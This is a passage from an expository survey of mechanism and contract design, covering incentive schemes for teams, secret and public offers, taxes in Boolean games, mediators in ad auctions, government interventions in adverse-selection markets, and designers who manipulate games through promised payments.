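The same problem arises when the designer can see each agent's choice but the value of a deal depends on how many others accept it. Suppose a company sells a messaging service to two customers. The service is worth 1 to a customer who uses it alone and 3 to each if both use it. At a price of 3, both buying is an equilibrium and so is neither buying. The company can guarantee that both buy by charging one slightly less than 1 and the other slightly less than 3. It then earns about 4 instead of 6.

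Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies what happens when a designer is not allowed to steer agents to a preferred equilibrium, or to offer them different contracts. The effects of these restrictions depend on whether agents become more or less eager to trade when others trade more. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2025) reviews later work on designers who want the best guarantee across all equilibria, like the pessimistic designers described earlier.

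Separate contracts can also lead to a wasteful outcome. Suppose a company licenses a technology to competing shops. A shop that refuses a licence loses customers to those that accept, so the company can charge shops for avoiding this loss, and may sell more licences than would be best for everyone together. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) traced the inefficiency of public contracts to such effects on agents who refuse. If the designer can make each agent's trade depend on messages from all the others, an efficient outcome becomes possible, with the harshest available punishment for anyone who deviates.

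Unequal treatment therefore results from what payments can depend on. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares Winter's scheme with one from active systems theory, a field that developed in parallel with mechanism design. In the active systems scheme, each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. The designer has to observe all the actions, but can then make the desired action dominant for everyone, without unequal pay and at almost no extra cost.

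### Keeping the offers secret

Winter's scheme assumes that the workers know each other's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) showed in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that a designer who makes secret offers can pay less and treat identical workers equally.

A worker who thinks the other will work with probability μ needs a bonus of 1/(0.25 + 0.25μ). The bonus is 4 if μ is 0, 8/3 if μ is 1/2, and 2 if μ is 1. Two workers with μ = 1/2 therefore cost less than one with μ = 0 and one with μ = 1, because the average bonus is 8/3 instead of 3.

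The designer can create this half-confidence with numbered offers. The designer secretly draws a whole number from 1 to m, gives it to one worker chosen by a coin toss, and gives the next number up to the other. Each worker sees only their own number and bonus. A worker with number 1 is offered a bonus of 4 and works whatever the other does. A worker with number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3. Because a worker with number 1 always works, a bonus of 8/3 is enough for the worker with number 2. A worker with number 3 can then count on a worker with number 2 to work, and the same reasoning continues up to number m. A worker with number m + 1 knows that the other has number m and will work, so a bonus of 2 is enough.

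The average total is 16/3 + 2/(3m). It is 6 in Winter's scheme, where m is 1, and falls toward 16/3, or about 5.33, as m grows. When m is large, nearly all offers are 8/3.

This saving depends on the workers' ability to follow a long chain of reasoning about one another. But the designer gets three quarters of the saving with m = 4, when the chain has only five numbers.

In the example, keeping rank secret lowers the designer's cost even when the workers' effort costs differ, as long as the higher is less than four times the lower. The worker with the higher effort cost gets the larger bonus, but the other worker's bonus is larger relative to their effort cost. When rank is secret, a tiny difference in effort costs changes the bonuses only slightly, whereas under public offers it can determine which worker gets twice as much as the other.

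The designer's advantage depends on keeping offers secret. If workers can prove to each other what they have been offered, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so, because if one stayed silent, the others would assume the worst and work less. The designer then does no better than with public offers. Halac and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many firms forbid their staff to discuss pay.

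Halac and colleagues also conclude that pay transparency could make discrimination worse, or that something other than the need for incentives causes discrimination. They derive this for a firm that wants only to secure effort as cheaply as possible. They acknowledge that transparency might still help against employers who discriminate out of prejudice.

### Other ways to lower the cost

The designer can also save money by changing who sees what, or who does which task. Suppose worker 1 moves first and worker 2 can see whether worker 1 worked. With a bonus of 2, worker 2 works if worker 1 did and shirks otherwise. If worker 1 shirks, the chance of success now falls from 100% to 25%, so a bonus of 4/3 is enough to make worker 1 work. If a single worker does both tasks, at a total effort cost of 2, a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make that worker do both. In every row of this table except the top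 one, the designer sees only whether the project succeeded.

| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sees both workers' effort | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One worker does both tasks | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Worker 2 sees what worker 1 did | 1.33 and 2 | 3.33 |
| The designer can rely on the better equilibrium | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Secret offers, joint work the only equilibrium | 2.67 and 2.67 | 5.33 |
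| Public offers, joint work the only equilibrium | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Equal public offers, joint work the only equilibrium | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The designer can also pay workers less if they can agree to change their behaviour together. If both are shirking with bonuses of 2, each can raise their payoff from 0.5 to 1 if they both switch to working. Winter showed that equal bonuses at this lower level are then the cheapest solution. An agreement between the players helps the designer here, though it could ruin the designer's plan in the congestion game.

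*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) gets the same low cost with public messages. Each worker announces either "collaborate" or "monopolize", and the two announcements determine the bonuses for success. The scheme is transparent and treats the workers equally, and full effort is the only outcome left after dominated strategies are repeatedly removed. To reach that outcome, the workers need to avoid dominated strategies and expect each other to do so, through several rounds of reasoning.

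### Which workers should the designer pay?

So far, the designer has wanted everyone to work. Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan studied a designer who must also decide whose effort is worth paying for, a problem they called combinatorial agency. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) explains that the best way to get a particular team to work is to pay each member a bonus just large enough to make them indifferent between working and shirking, and to pay everyone else nothing. The bonus equals the member's effort cost divided by how much their effort adds to the chance of success when the rest of the team works.

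Let success be worth V to the designer. In the two-worker project, the designer earns 0.25V on average by paying nobody. Getting one worker to work takes a bonus of 4, which the designer pays half the time, so the designer earns 0.5V − 2 on average. If both work, the designer earns V − 4. Paying only one worker is never best, so the designer pays nobody if V is below 5.33 and both workers if it is above. Joint work is worth the effort whenever V is above 2.67, so the designer's inability to see effort prevents worthwhile joint work when V is between 2.67 and 5.33.

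The pattern changes when the workers can replace one another. Suppose each worker who makes an effort finds a solution half of the time, a worker who shirks never finds one, and one solution is enough. The chance of success is then 0 if neither worker makes an effort, 0.5 if one does and 0.75 if both do. One worker needs a bonus of 2, at an average cost of 1. Two workers need a bonus of 4 each, at an average total cost of 6, because each worker's effort adds only 0.25 to the chance of success when the other also makes an effort. The designer therefore pays one worker when V is between 2 and 20, and both only when V is above 20, although the second worker's effort is worth more than it costs whenever V is above 4.

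In this second project, the designer does not have to pay extra to rule out a bad equilibrium. A worker's effort adds least when the other worker also works, so a bonus large enough to motivate a worker in that case is large enough in every case.

Comparing every possible team is impractical when there are many workers, so researchers have looked for fast methods that guarantee the designer a fixed fraction of the best possible profit. The answer depends on how the workers' contributions combine:

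- **Submodular rewards.** Each worker adds less as the team grows. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) gives a fast method that guarantees a fixed fraction and only needs to ask how much particular teams would produce. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) proves that no fast method limited to such questions can guarantee more than 70%, unless P = NP.
- **XOS rewards.** A team is worth the highest of several totals, as when each worker has a fixed score on each of several projects and the team takes on whichever suits it best. According to the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a fixed fraction is possible here too, but the method also has to ask which team would be worth most after subtracting a given price for each worker.
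- **Subadditive rewards.** Two teams together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. In this broader class, the guaranteed fraction has to shrink as the number of workers grows, at least in proportion to 1/√n.

All three classes exclude the teamwork in Winter's model, in which workers make each other more productive. Contracts for these classes can still have several equilibria. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) shows how to modify a contract for submodular rewards so that every equilibrium, including those in which a mediator recommends actions, gives the designer a fixed fraction of the original profit. No such guarantee is possible for XOS rewards.

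When workers' efforts are complementary, the gap can be very large. Suppose success in the ten-worker project is worth 2,000. The designer pays 20 and earns 1,980 if she can rely on the good equilibrium. If she uses public bonuses and wants a guarantee, she does best to pay nobody, and earns about 2.

Recent work also studies how much profit the designer loses by paying agents fairly. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* limits the ratio between agents' payments. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) considers agents who each have several actions. When rewards are submodular, it gives a fast method that achieves a fixed fraction of the best equal-pay profit. For XOS rewards, it proves that no comparable method exists, with or without equal pay. *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) tests fairness by swapping two agents' contracts and working out who would still work. It finds that setting a minimum on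 each agent's wage is enough to make a contract fair.

### Payments based on noisy evidence

Success is one kind of evidence about what the workers did. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, studies evidence in general. When the game ends, an observer receives one of a fixed list of signals, with probabilities that depend on how the players acted. The designer can reward or fine each player according to the signal. If U contains the players' original payoffs for each way the game can end, Φ the probability of each signal in each case, and Λ the fine for each player after each signal, then the new expected payoffs are

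E = U − ΛΦ.

Schwartzbach proved that a designer can produce every possible E only if the signals reveal essentially everything that happened. The two-worker project, for example, can end in four ways but has only two signals, success and failure. The designer can treat a lone shirker differently from the colleague who worked only by offering them different contracts in advance. The designer also cannot set a worker's expected pay separately for zero, one and two people working. Whatever the bonuses and fines, expected pay when one person works is two thirds of what it is when nobody works plus one third of what it is when both do. Any reward for joint work therefore also rewards a worker who shirks alone.

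A designer who wants only one particular outcome needs much less information, especially if fines are allowed. In the two-worker project, the designer can promise each worker 1 for success and fine each slightly more than 3 for failure. Each worker then does better by working, whatever the other does. Both work, the project succeeds, and the designer pays a total of 2, the same as if effort were visible. The workers also get identical contracts. The higher totals in the table therefore come from both the ban on fines and the lack of information. But a worker who accepts this contract risks losing more than 3 because of a colleague's laziness, and so might turn the job down.

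Players can make such fines credible by paying a deposit before the game starts, for example into a blockchain program that returns the money only if the evidence is in their favour. Schwartzbach applies this to online trade between strangers, where neither buyer nor seller should gain by cheating. Another application is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data.

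Weak evidence requires large deposits. If a cheat gains 1 and the evidence exposes cheating 10% of the time, the fine has to be more than 10. To make cheating worse than honesty by a margin of 1, the fine has to be 20, and each further 1 of margin adds another 10. Schwartzbach proved that, in one class of schemes, the largest fine always has to increase in proportion to the margin.

Linear programming can find the smallest suitable deposits quickly if players can see all earlier moves. Schwartzbach conjectures that finding them is hard when players cannot. As with ordinary payment promises, the intended behaviour must also be free of random choices.

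### Taxes on players who put a goal first

Deposits work only if players would give up any goal for enough money. Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, study players who each have a goal they would never give up to save money. In a Boolean game, each player controls some true-or-false variables, and each player's goal is a logical formula that may include other players' variables. Each setting of a variable has a cost, and the designer can add a tax that depends only on the player's own choice.

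A player's payoff is 1 + μ − e if the goal is met and −e if it is not, where e is what the player spends on costs and taxes, and μ is the most the player could spend. The payoff is therefore at least 1 if the goal is met and at most 0 if it is not. Taxes can affect only the choice among ways of meeting the goal, or among ways of missing it.

In a case with the same structure as one of the paper's examples, a bus company's goal is to connect two towns. It can run buses on a direct road for free or through a village at a cost of 10. A villager's goal is to have a bus. Without a tax, the company takes the direct road. If the designer taxes the direct road at 11, the company goes through the village, and both goals are met. But no tax will make the company run no buses.

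Wooldridge and colleagues showed that such taxes can make a desired outcome an equilibrium if and only if no player who misses their goal in that outcome could reach it by changing only their own choices. The designer can stop players from switching to save money by taxing every other choice slightly more than the players' highest total cost. But no tax outweighs a goal, so a player who misses their goal will still switch if that would achieve it. Taxing whole combinations of actions would do no better here, because those taxes would not outweigh a goal either.

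Taxes can also give a game a stable outcome that it would otherwise lack. In another of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 play a version of matching pennies as long as player 1's variable p is true, and player 1 keeps it true because making it false costs 1. A tax of 10 on making p true leads player 1 to make it false. Players 2 and 3 can then both reach their goals by making their variables true. The outcome that the paper names instead, in which all three variables are false, is not an equilibrium, because player 3 would change its variable to reach its goal.

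Bad equilibria can be impossible to remove. Suppose that two players each control one variable and both have the goal of making the variables match, while the designer wants both variables to be true. If both are false, a player who switches alone misses the goal, so no tax can make switching worthwhile. In the two-worker project, by contrast, a bonus of 4 was enough to get one worker to move first.

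Finding suitable taxes is probably harder than the NP-complete problems described earlier. Even checking that an outcome is an equilibrium can take a very long time when players have many variables. Wooldridge and colleagues proved that deciding whether some tax produces a good equilibrium is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP. They claim that deciding whether some tax makes every equilibrium good is also complete for Σ₂ᵖ, but their proof shows only that this second problem is at least as hard as the first. To rule out bad equilibria, the designer must also find, for every bad outcome, a player who would leave it, and the proof does not account for this search.

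In games that continue indefinitely, a tax can also depend on what happened earlier. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) proves that such taxes can achieve strictly more than fixed ones. For example, a designer might want a delivery robot to alternate between two equally good routes. A fixed tax either makes one route better for the robot or leaves them equal, in which case the robot might alternate but has no reason to. A tax on repeating the last route makes alternating the cheapest choice.

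## What if the designer does not know what the players want?

A designer who promises payments has to know how much each player could gain by deviating, and often only the players know that. An advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, and a bank knows how many of its old loans are likely to go bad. The designer can ask, but players may lie if they expect their answers to affect the outcome.

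In mechanism design, the designer writes the rules of the game. Each player has a type, which determines how much that player values each outcome. Neither the designer nor the other players can see it. The designer could choose from endless possible rules, but the revelation principle narrows the search. If players would reach certain outcomes in equilibrium under some set of rules, they can also reach them under rules where each player only reports a type and reporting it honestly is an equilibrium.

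Suppose two people bid for a painting. Each values it at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half of their value. The designer could instead ask the bidders for their values and have a program bid half of each report. If a bidder with a value of 80 reports 60, the program bids 30, which is no better for them than the 40 it would bid if they were honest. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, with the same outcome as the original auction. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, describe the program as an interface layer that acts strategically on each player's behalf.

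### The step that needs a free hand

To use the revelation principle, the designer must be able to collect reports from the players and turn them into an outcome. A designer who can only promise payments receives no reports and sees only what the players do.

Some designers can add a layer but cannot stop players from going around it. This does no harm if the layer copies an equilibrium of the old game, because no player gains by being the only one to depart from it. But the main use of the principle is to find the rules, out of all possible rules, that give the best outcome, and then put them in place. If players can still act directly in the old game, they may prefer to do so, and those rules may then fail.

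### One promise for two types

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which no amount of money is enough. Player 1 chooses U or D and has one of two types. The designer wants the first type to choose U and the second to choose D. This is already an equilibrium, but the designer wants each choice to be best for that type even if player 2 unexpectedly chooses L. The designer therefore promises to pay player 1 x for U and y for D if player 2 chooses L.

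| Player 1's payoff if player 2 chooses L | U | D | Desired choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First type** | 0 + x | 7 + y | U |
| **Second type** | 5 + x | 4 + y | D |

The first type will choose U only if x − y is at least 7, and the second will choose D only if x − y is at most −1. The designer cannot tell the types apart, so the same x and y would have to meet both conditions, and no such numbers exist.

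If the designer knew the type, it could simply promise slightly more than 7 for U or slightly more than 1 for D. Neither promise would cost anything, because player 2 does not choose L in the equilibrium. A designer who knows the payoffs can secure any outcome at some price, but when types are private, there may be no price at which it can secure even an equilibrium.

The designer wants the first type to choose U and the second to choose D, but a promise makes U more attractive to both types by the same amount. Without payments, U is 7 worse than D for the first type and 1 better for the second, so any promise that attracts the first type to U also attracts the second. Asking player 1 for their type and basing the promises on the answer would not help, because each type could give the other's answer and make the other's choice.

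### Auctions in which promises still work

Monderer and Tennenholtz also found a large class of cases in which the designer does not need to know the players' types. These cases involve the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidders report what each bundle of goods is worth to them. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays the loss their presence causes the other bidders.

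For example, suppose an auctioneer sells two neighbouring plots of land. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and either plot alone at nothing. Bidder 2 values the east plot at 4, and bidder 3 values the west plot at 3. Bidder 1 gets both plots and pays 7, the total value the others would have received without bidder 1. Bidder 1's report affects whether bidder 1 wins but not the price, so bidder 1 gains nothing by lying. Honesty is a dominant strategy for every bidder. In the general version, each bidder also pays or receives an amount that depends only on the others' reports, which does not change anyone's incentives.

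An outside party might still want to change how people bid, because bidding truthfully on every bundle takes a lot of communication. With 20 goods, there are more than a million bundles. VCG auctions have other equilibria in which bidders report values only for the bundles on a shared list, and treat any other bundle as worth no more than the best listed bundle inside it. With four goods, a, b, c and d, the list might contain only ab, cd and abcd, so each bidder reports three numbers instead of fifteen. The auctioneer may then miss the most valuable allocation, for instance if one bidder wants only a and another wants only b.

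Such a list gives an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. For every bundle on it, the list must also contain the bundle of all the remaining goods, and for any two bundles with no goods in common, it must contain the two combined. (The empty bundle counts as listed.)

The outside party can secure this equilibrium without paying anything, even though it cannot change the auction or see anyone's true values. It can see whether each report fits the list, so it promises a very large payment to any bidder whose report fits if at least one other bidder's does not. Using the list is then best even for a bidder who expects others to ignore it. Everyone therefore uses the list, and the outside party owes nothing.

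A bidder could still lie about the value of a listed bundle without the outside party noticing. To rule this out, Monderer and Tennenholtz require the auction to be frugal, meaning it never gives bidders goods that add nothing to the value they reported. Bidders who use the list then receive only listed bundles. They have reported the true value of those bundles, so the usual argument for honesty applies.

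In an auction that is not frugal, a bidder can gain by lying. In one example, a bidder who reports honestly gets a and b, which together are worth 1 to that bidder. By misreporting, the bidder also gets c, which raises the total value to 1.1. The bidder pays nothing in either case. Under the reported values, c is worth nothing to this bidder, so the auctioneer sees no harm in adding it.

Promises work here because every type of bidder should take the same visible action, submitting a report that fits the list. Only the honest valuations of the listed bundles depend on the bidder's type, and the auction's rules already reward reporting those. But in the game with U and D, each type should take a different action, and the designer has to give every type a reason to do so with a single pair of promises.

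### Offering to play for the players

A designer who cannot change any payoffs may still be able to act for players who ask for help. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz call such a designer a mediator in *Mediators in position auctions* (2009). Players can either report their types to the mediator and let it choose their actions, or play directly. The mediator announces in advance what it will do in each case.

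Suppose two people value a painting at 8 and 5, and both use a mediator in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The mediator bids 5 for the first person and 2.5 for the second, so the first wins and pays 5, as in a VCG auction. If only one of them uses the mediator, it bids that person's full value. To win without the mediator, the first person would have to bid at least 5 and the second at least 8, so neither gains by leaving. Unlike the program that bids half of each value, this mediator does not rely on any assumption about how likely different values are.

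The mediator could more strongly deter people from leaving by bidding twice the value of whoever stays. But then a loyal client might have to pay 16 for a painting worth 8. Ashlagi and colleagues consider such threats unrealistic and look for mediators under which an honest client can never lose money, whatever the others do.

The idea also applies to position auctions, which search engines use to sell advertising space. The highest bidder gets the most prominent position, the second highest gets the next one, and so on. In the common next-price version, the price per click for each advertiser is the bid of the advertiser just below. Honest bidding is not always an equilibrium. Suppose three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4, and the two positions bring 100 and 80 clicks. If all three bid these values, the first advertiser pays 8 per click and gains 200. If it bid 7 instead, it would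 take the second position at 4 per click and gain 480.

If all three use the mediator, it submits the following bids.

| Value per click | Mediator's bid | Clicks | Price per click | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 4.80 | 520 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

These are the prices that a VCG auction would charge. If one advertiser bids directly, the mediator bids the other two advertisers' full values. The first advertiser could then gain at most 480 and the second at most 320, while the third could get a position only at a loss. So no advertiser has a reason to bid directly, and the mediator achieves the outcome of a VCG auction without changing the rules of the next-price auction.

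Ashlagi and colleagues proved that a suitable mediator exists whenever the auction has three properties. The price of a position must depend only on the bids for lower positions, each outcome that a VCG auction could produce must be achievable with some set of bids, and higher bids must never lead to lower prices. If any one of these properties is missing, a suitable mediator may not exist.

Even the tie-breaking rule can determine whether a mediator can produce the VCG outcome. Suppose advertisers pay their own bids, and their values are 10, 5 and 5. A VCG auction would charge the winners of both positions 5, so the mediator has to bid 5 for each of them. If the tie-breaking rule favours the wrong advertiser, no mediator can produce the VCG outcome. If the earliest bid wins a tie, the mediator can produce it by submitting the bid of the advertiser whose value is 10 before the others.

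An auctioneer that adopted VCG rules directly would not need a mediator. Varian and Harris reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014) that Facebook sold its advertisements by VCG auction, while Google and Microsoft used a next-price auction for search advertisements.

Real intermediaries may also have other aims. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2019) studies agencies that bid for several advertisers at once. An agency can coordinate its clients' bids to keep prices down, which can reduce the auctioneer's revenue and put advertisers in the wrong positions. Both kinds of auction are vulnerable, although the VCG auction raised more revenue.

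### Intervening beside a private market

A government that wants to revive a frozen financial market has to make offers that firms can refuse. A firm's payoff from refusing depends on the government's offer, because the offer affects which firms remain in the private market and therefore what private buyers will pay. In most of mechanism design, the payoff from refusing is fixed in advance.

*Overcoming Adverse Selection* (Tirole, 2011) illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose each firm needs 0.5 to start a project with a net gain of 0.3. It can raise the money only by selling an old asset, which will pay 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. Only the firm knows this probability, and buyers consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. At a price of 0.5, firms sell if their asset is worth up to 0.8, because selling also lets them gain 0.3 from the project. The assets on sale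 are then worth only 0.4 on average, so buyers refuse to pay 0.5. A lower price would not fund the project, so nothing is sold.

The government can restart the market by buying the assets worth less than 0.2. The remaining assets on sale are worth between 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 on average, so private buyers will now pay 0.5. But the government has to pay 0.5 too, because if it offered less, the owners of the assets it wants to buy would wait and sell in the revived market. Those assets are worth only 0.1 on average, so the government loses 0.4 on each. It buys from 20% of firms, so its loss is 0.08 per firm in the economy.

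Closing the private market would not save money. The government would have to buy from 80% of firms at 0.5, losing 0.1 on each, for the same total loss of 0.08. The price has to be 0.5 in either case, because a firm whose asset is worth 0.8 would otherwise keep it and give up the project. Since private buyers break even, the government bears the same loss whether or not they take part.

The projects are worth 0.24 per firm in the economy, and the 0.08 is a transfer from taxpayers to firms. The intervention is therefore worthwhile unless raising a unit of tax revenue causes more than 3 units of additional harm. Tirole also points out that firms that expect a rescue have less reason to create good assets.

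In *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, Philippon and Skreta (2012) reached similar conclusions about firms that need to borrow. Joining a government programme suggests that a firm's assets are weak. Firms that stay out look better, so private lenders charge them less. The government cannot attract only the good firms, because any terms that lead them to join and invest also attract worse firms. Any programme that increases investment therefore costs money, but for a given increase, the cheapest programmes cost the same whether they are small or large. Closing the private market does not lower this minimum cost.

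The two models differ on what the government should offer. In Tirole's model, the government buys the weakest assets outright, takes stakes in firms with middling assets and leaves the strongest to the market. Philippon and Skreta find that loans and loan guarantees are cheaper than buying shares. In their main model, contracts can depend only on a firm's total income, so the government cannot deal with the old assets separately.

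A private market can even help the government. If firms can switch to riskier projects, and private lenders can detect this but the government cannot, Philippon and Skreta recommend that the government lend only part of the money. It can then watch the rate that private lenders charge for the rest and threaten to match it if it rises.

These results assume that private lenders and buyers compete until they just break even. An outside party with market power can respond in ways that make the designer's efforts backfire. Mekonnen (2025), in *Luck Out or Outpay?*, studies a free public service with limited capacity that operates beside a monopolist. The monopolist restricts its supply so that more people crowd into the public service, which makes customers willing to pay more for guaranteed access. Expanding the public service always hurts the monopolist and can leave consumers worse off.

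Other designers control one stage of a process but not the next. *Optimal Mechanism Design with Aftermarket Interactions* (Zhang, 2015) considers the sale of an object to one of several firms, when the winner will then compete with an established rival. The seller has little or no control over that competition but can decide what the rival learns. The seller earns the most by fully revealing the winner's production costs. A rival that learns these costs are low has reason to produce less, which makes winning more valuable to an efficient firm. *Delegated Contracts* (2025) examines a designer who can reach an agent only through an intermediary, as in a supply chain, when the intermediary and the agent both have private information. It gives a general way to calculate what the designer loses by not dealing with the agent directly, and works out how far the designer should restrict the contracts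 the intermediary may offer.

### Can a computer choose the rules?

Even a designer who can replace the whole game may find it hard to choose the best rules. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design the rules for each situation, an approach now called automated mechanism design. General-purpose rules such as the VCG auction usually require payments, which may be unacceptable in a vote. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without payments, any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards lying. Rules designed for a particular situation can avoid this problem because they only have to work for the preferences that people there might have.

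The computer receives a list of outcomes and each player's possible types, with their probabilities. It has to choose an outcome for every combination of reported types so that no player gains by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best such rule is NP-complete, even with only two players and the goal of maximising their total payoff.

The proof for dominant strategies uses the problem of choosing a given number of points in a network so that no two are connected. Each player has a type for each point. When both players report the same point, the rule can give them either a good outcome or a poor one. If it gives the good outcome for two connected points, one player will sometimes gain by lying. Choosing where to give the good outcome therefore means choosing points so that no two are connected.

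The problem becomes easy if the rule may choose outcomes at random. The computer then chooses probabilities instead of making all-or-nothing decisions, and linear programming can find the best probabilities quickly. Allowing randomness never hurts the designer and sometimes helps. The number of players still has to be small, because 20 players with two types each can submit more than a million combinations of reports.

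Randomness does not help in the same way when a designer fills in the open cells of an existing game. If the designer announces that a lottery will determine a payoff after the players have acted, they respond as if the cell contained the lottery's average payoff. Brill and colleagues proved that choosing the payoffs remains hard in symmetric games even when the designer can use any number in a range.

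The difference arises because the revelation principle lets the designer assume that everyone will report honestly. The only unknowns are then the probabilities in the rule, and the conditions for honesty are linear. When the old game stays in place, the players' responses are also unknown, and the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear.

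## What happens when the designer is a player, or means harm?

With his promises, Al Capone gave up the equivalent of two years in prison and saved his robbers four. The police can make promises too. *Manipulation in Games*, by Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, gives each robber a third option, confessing to the robbery. If either robber confesses, the police can convict both, and each gets the maximum of four years. The table shows how many years each robber saves compared with that maximum, with robber 1 first.

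| | Silent | Testify | Confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Testify** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither robber has any reason to confess, and both testify. The police commander then makes each robber two offers. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent will go free and receive a reward worth one year, for a payoff of 5. A robber who confesses while the other testifies will get two years off, for a payoff of 2. Confessing is now better than testifying if the other robber stays silent or testifies, and no worse if the other confesses. Both therefore confess, so neither offer applies and the commander owes nothing. Their total time in prison rises from six years to eight.

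The commander's plan requires no payment because joint confession was already an equilibrium. If one robber confesses, the other gets four years whether or not he confesses, so he cannot gain by switching. A trusted outsider can secure any equilibrium without paying, even one that is terrible for the players.

### How much good or harm can an outsider do?

Eidenbenz and colleagues define leverage for designers who want to help the players and malicious leverage for those who want to hurt them. Let U(z) be the players' total payoff at outcome z, before any payments, and V(z) the total that the designer pays there. For a single outcome z,

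leverage = U(z) − V(z) − (highest original total),

malicious leverage = (lowest original total) − U(z) − 2V(z),

where the original totals are those of all outcomes in which nobody used a dominated strategy before the designer intervened. If a result is negative, the leverage is 0, because the designer would do better to leave the game alone. Payments count twice for a malicious designer, who loses the money and also sees the players gain it.

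Capone's leverage is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. The commander's malicious leverage is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the confessions had cost the commander the equivalent of just one year, the malicious leverage would have been 0. "Malicious" describes only the effect on the players, and Eidenbenz and colleagues point out that such a designer may be morally in the right.

Both measures are conservative. In the congestion game, no strategy is dominated, so the original outcomes include those in which the agents use different lines and get a total of 10. The leverage is therefore 0, even though free promises would prevent collisions. Eidenbenz and colleagues also define an average version, which assumes that players choose at random among their undominated strategies. In the congestion game, promises raise the average total from 7.5 to 10, so the leverage on this version is 2.5.

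The cautious measure can also miss harm. In a coordination game from *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002), two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. An outsider can make both choose B without paying anything, by promising each player 2 for choosing B when the other chooses A. This halves the total for players who would otherwise have agreed on A. The malicious leverage is still 0, because without the promise the players might have chosen different actions and got nothing.

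Eidenbenz and colleagues proved that neither kind of leverage is possible in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, which include all zero-sum games. A set of outcomes also has no leverage if every outcome in it was undominated to begin with, or if at least one was and the designer has to keep the whole set. Eidenbenz and colleagues claim that one such outcome is always enough, but the prisoners' dilemma is a counterexample. If Capone accepts any outcome at all, his set includes the undominated one in which both robbers testify, yet he can still gain 2 by getting them to stay silent.

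Finding the single outcome with the most leverage is fast, because the price formula applies to each outcome separately. Sets of outcomes can have much more leverage than any of their members, but their leverage is harder to compute. For the average version, Eidenbenz and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the true leverage, unless P = NP. For the cautious version, they argued that computing leverage is at least as hard as computing the price of a set, which Chen and colleagues later proved to be NP-hard. But the argument uses the false claim to dismiss sets that contain an undominated outcome, so it does not cover those sets.

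### A designer with a stake in the game

Capone and the commander do not go to prison themselves. In *Internal Implementation* (2010), Anderson, Shoham and Altman study a designer who is one of the players. This player can promise payments to the others before the game starts, but the money comes out of the player's own payoff. One of their examples is a prisoners' dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
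|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without promises, both players defect and each gets 3. Suppose player 1 can make promises and wants player 2 to cooperate. By defecting instead of cooperating, player 2 gains 2 if player 1 cooperates and 3 if player 1 defects. Player 1 therefore promises to pay player 2 for cooperating. The payment is 2 if player 1 also cooperates and 3 if player 1 defects, plus a tiny amount to break ties.

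| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 3 | 3, 3 |

Cooperation is now dominant for player 2, but player 1 still prefers to defect, because 9 − 3 is more than 7 − 2. Player 1 gets 6, twice as much as before, while player 2 gets just over 3. An outside designer who wanted a high total would have chosen mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 14 instead of 9.

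Player 1 could bring about mutual cooperation by promising player 2 a payment of 5 if player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects. Defecting would then leave player 1 with only 4, so player 1's cooperation would be credible and both would cooperate. Player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 9. But player 1 has no wish to make this promise, because most of the benefit would go to player 2.

Anderson and his co-authors show that the power to make such promises does not help player 1 in a zero-sum game. The promises can only add to what player 2 gets from any choice, and the two players' payoffs still sum to zero. Player 2 can therefore still secure the original value of the game, so player 1 cannot get more than before.

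In other games, the power to promise payments can be worth any amount. Suppose player 2 chooses between two actions. The first gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and player 1 nothing, and the second gives player 2 nothing and player 1 a million. If player 1 promises player 2 slightly more than 1 for taking the second action, player 2 will take it, and player 1 will gain almost a million.

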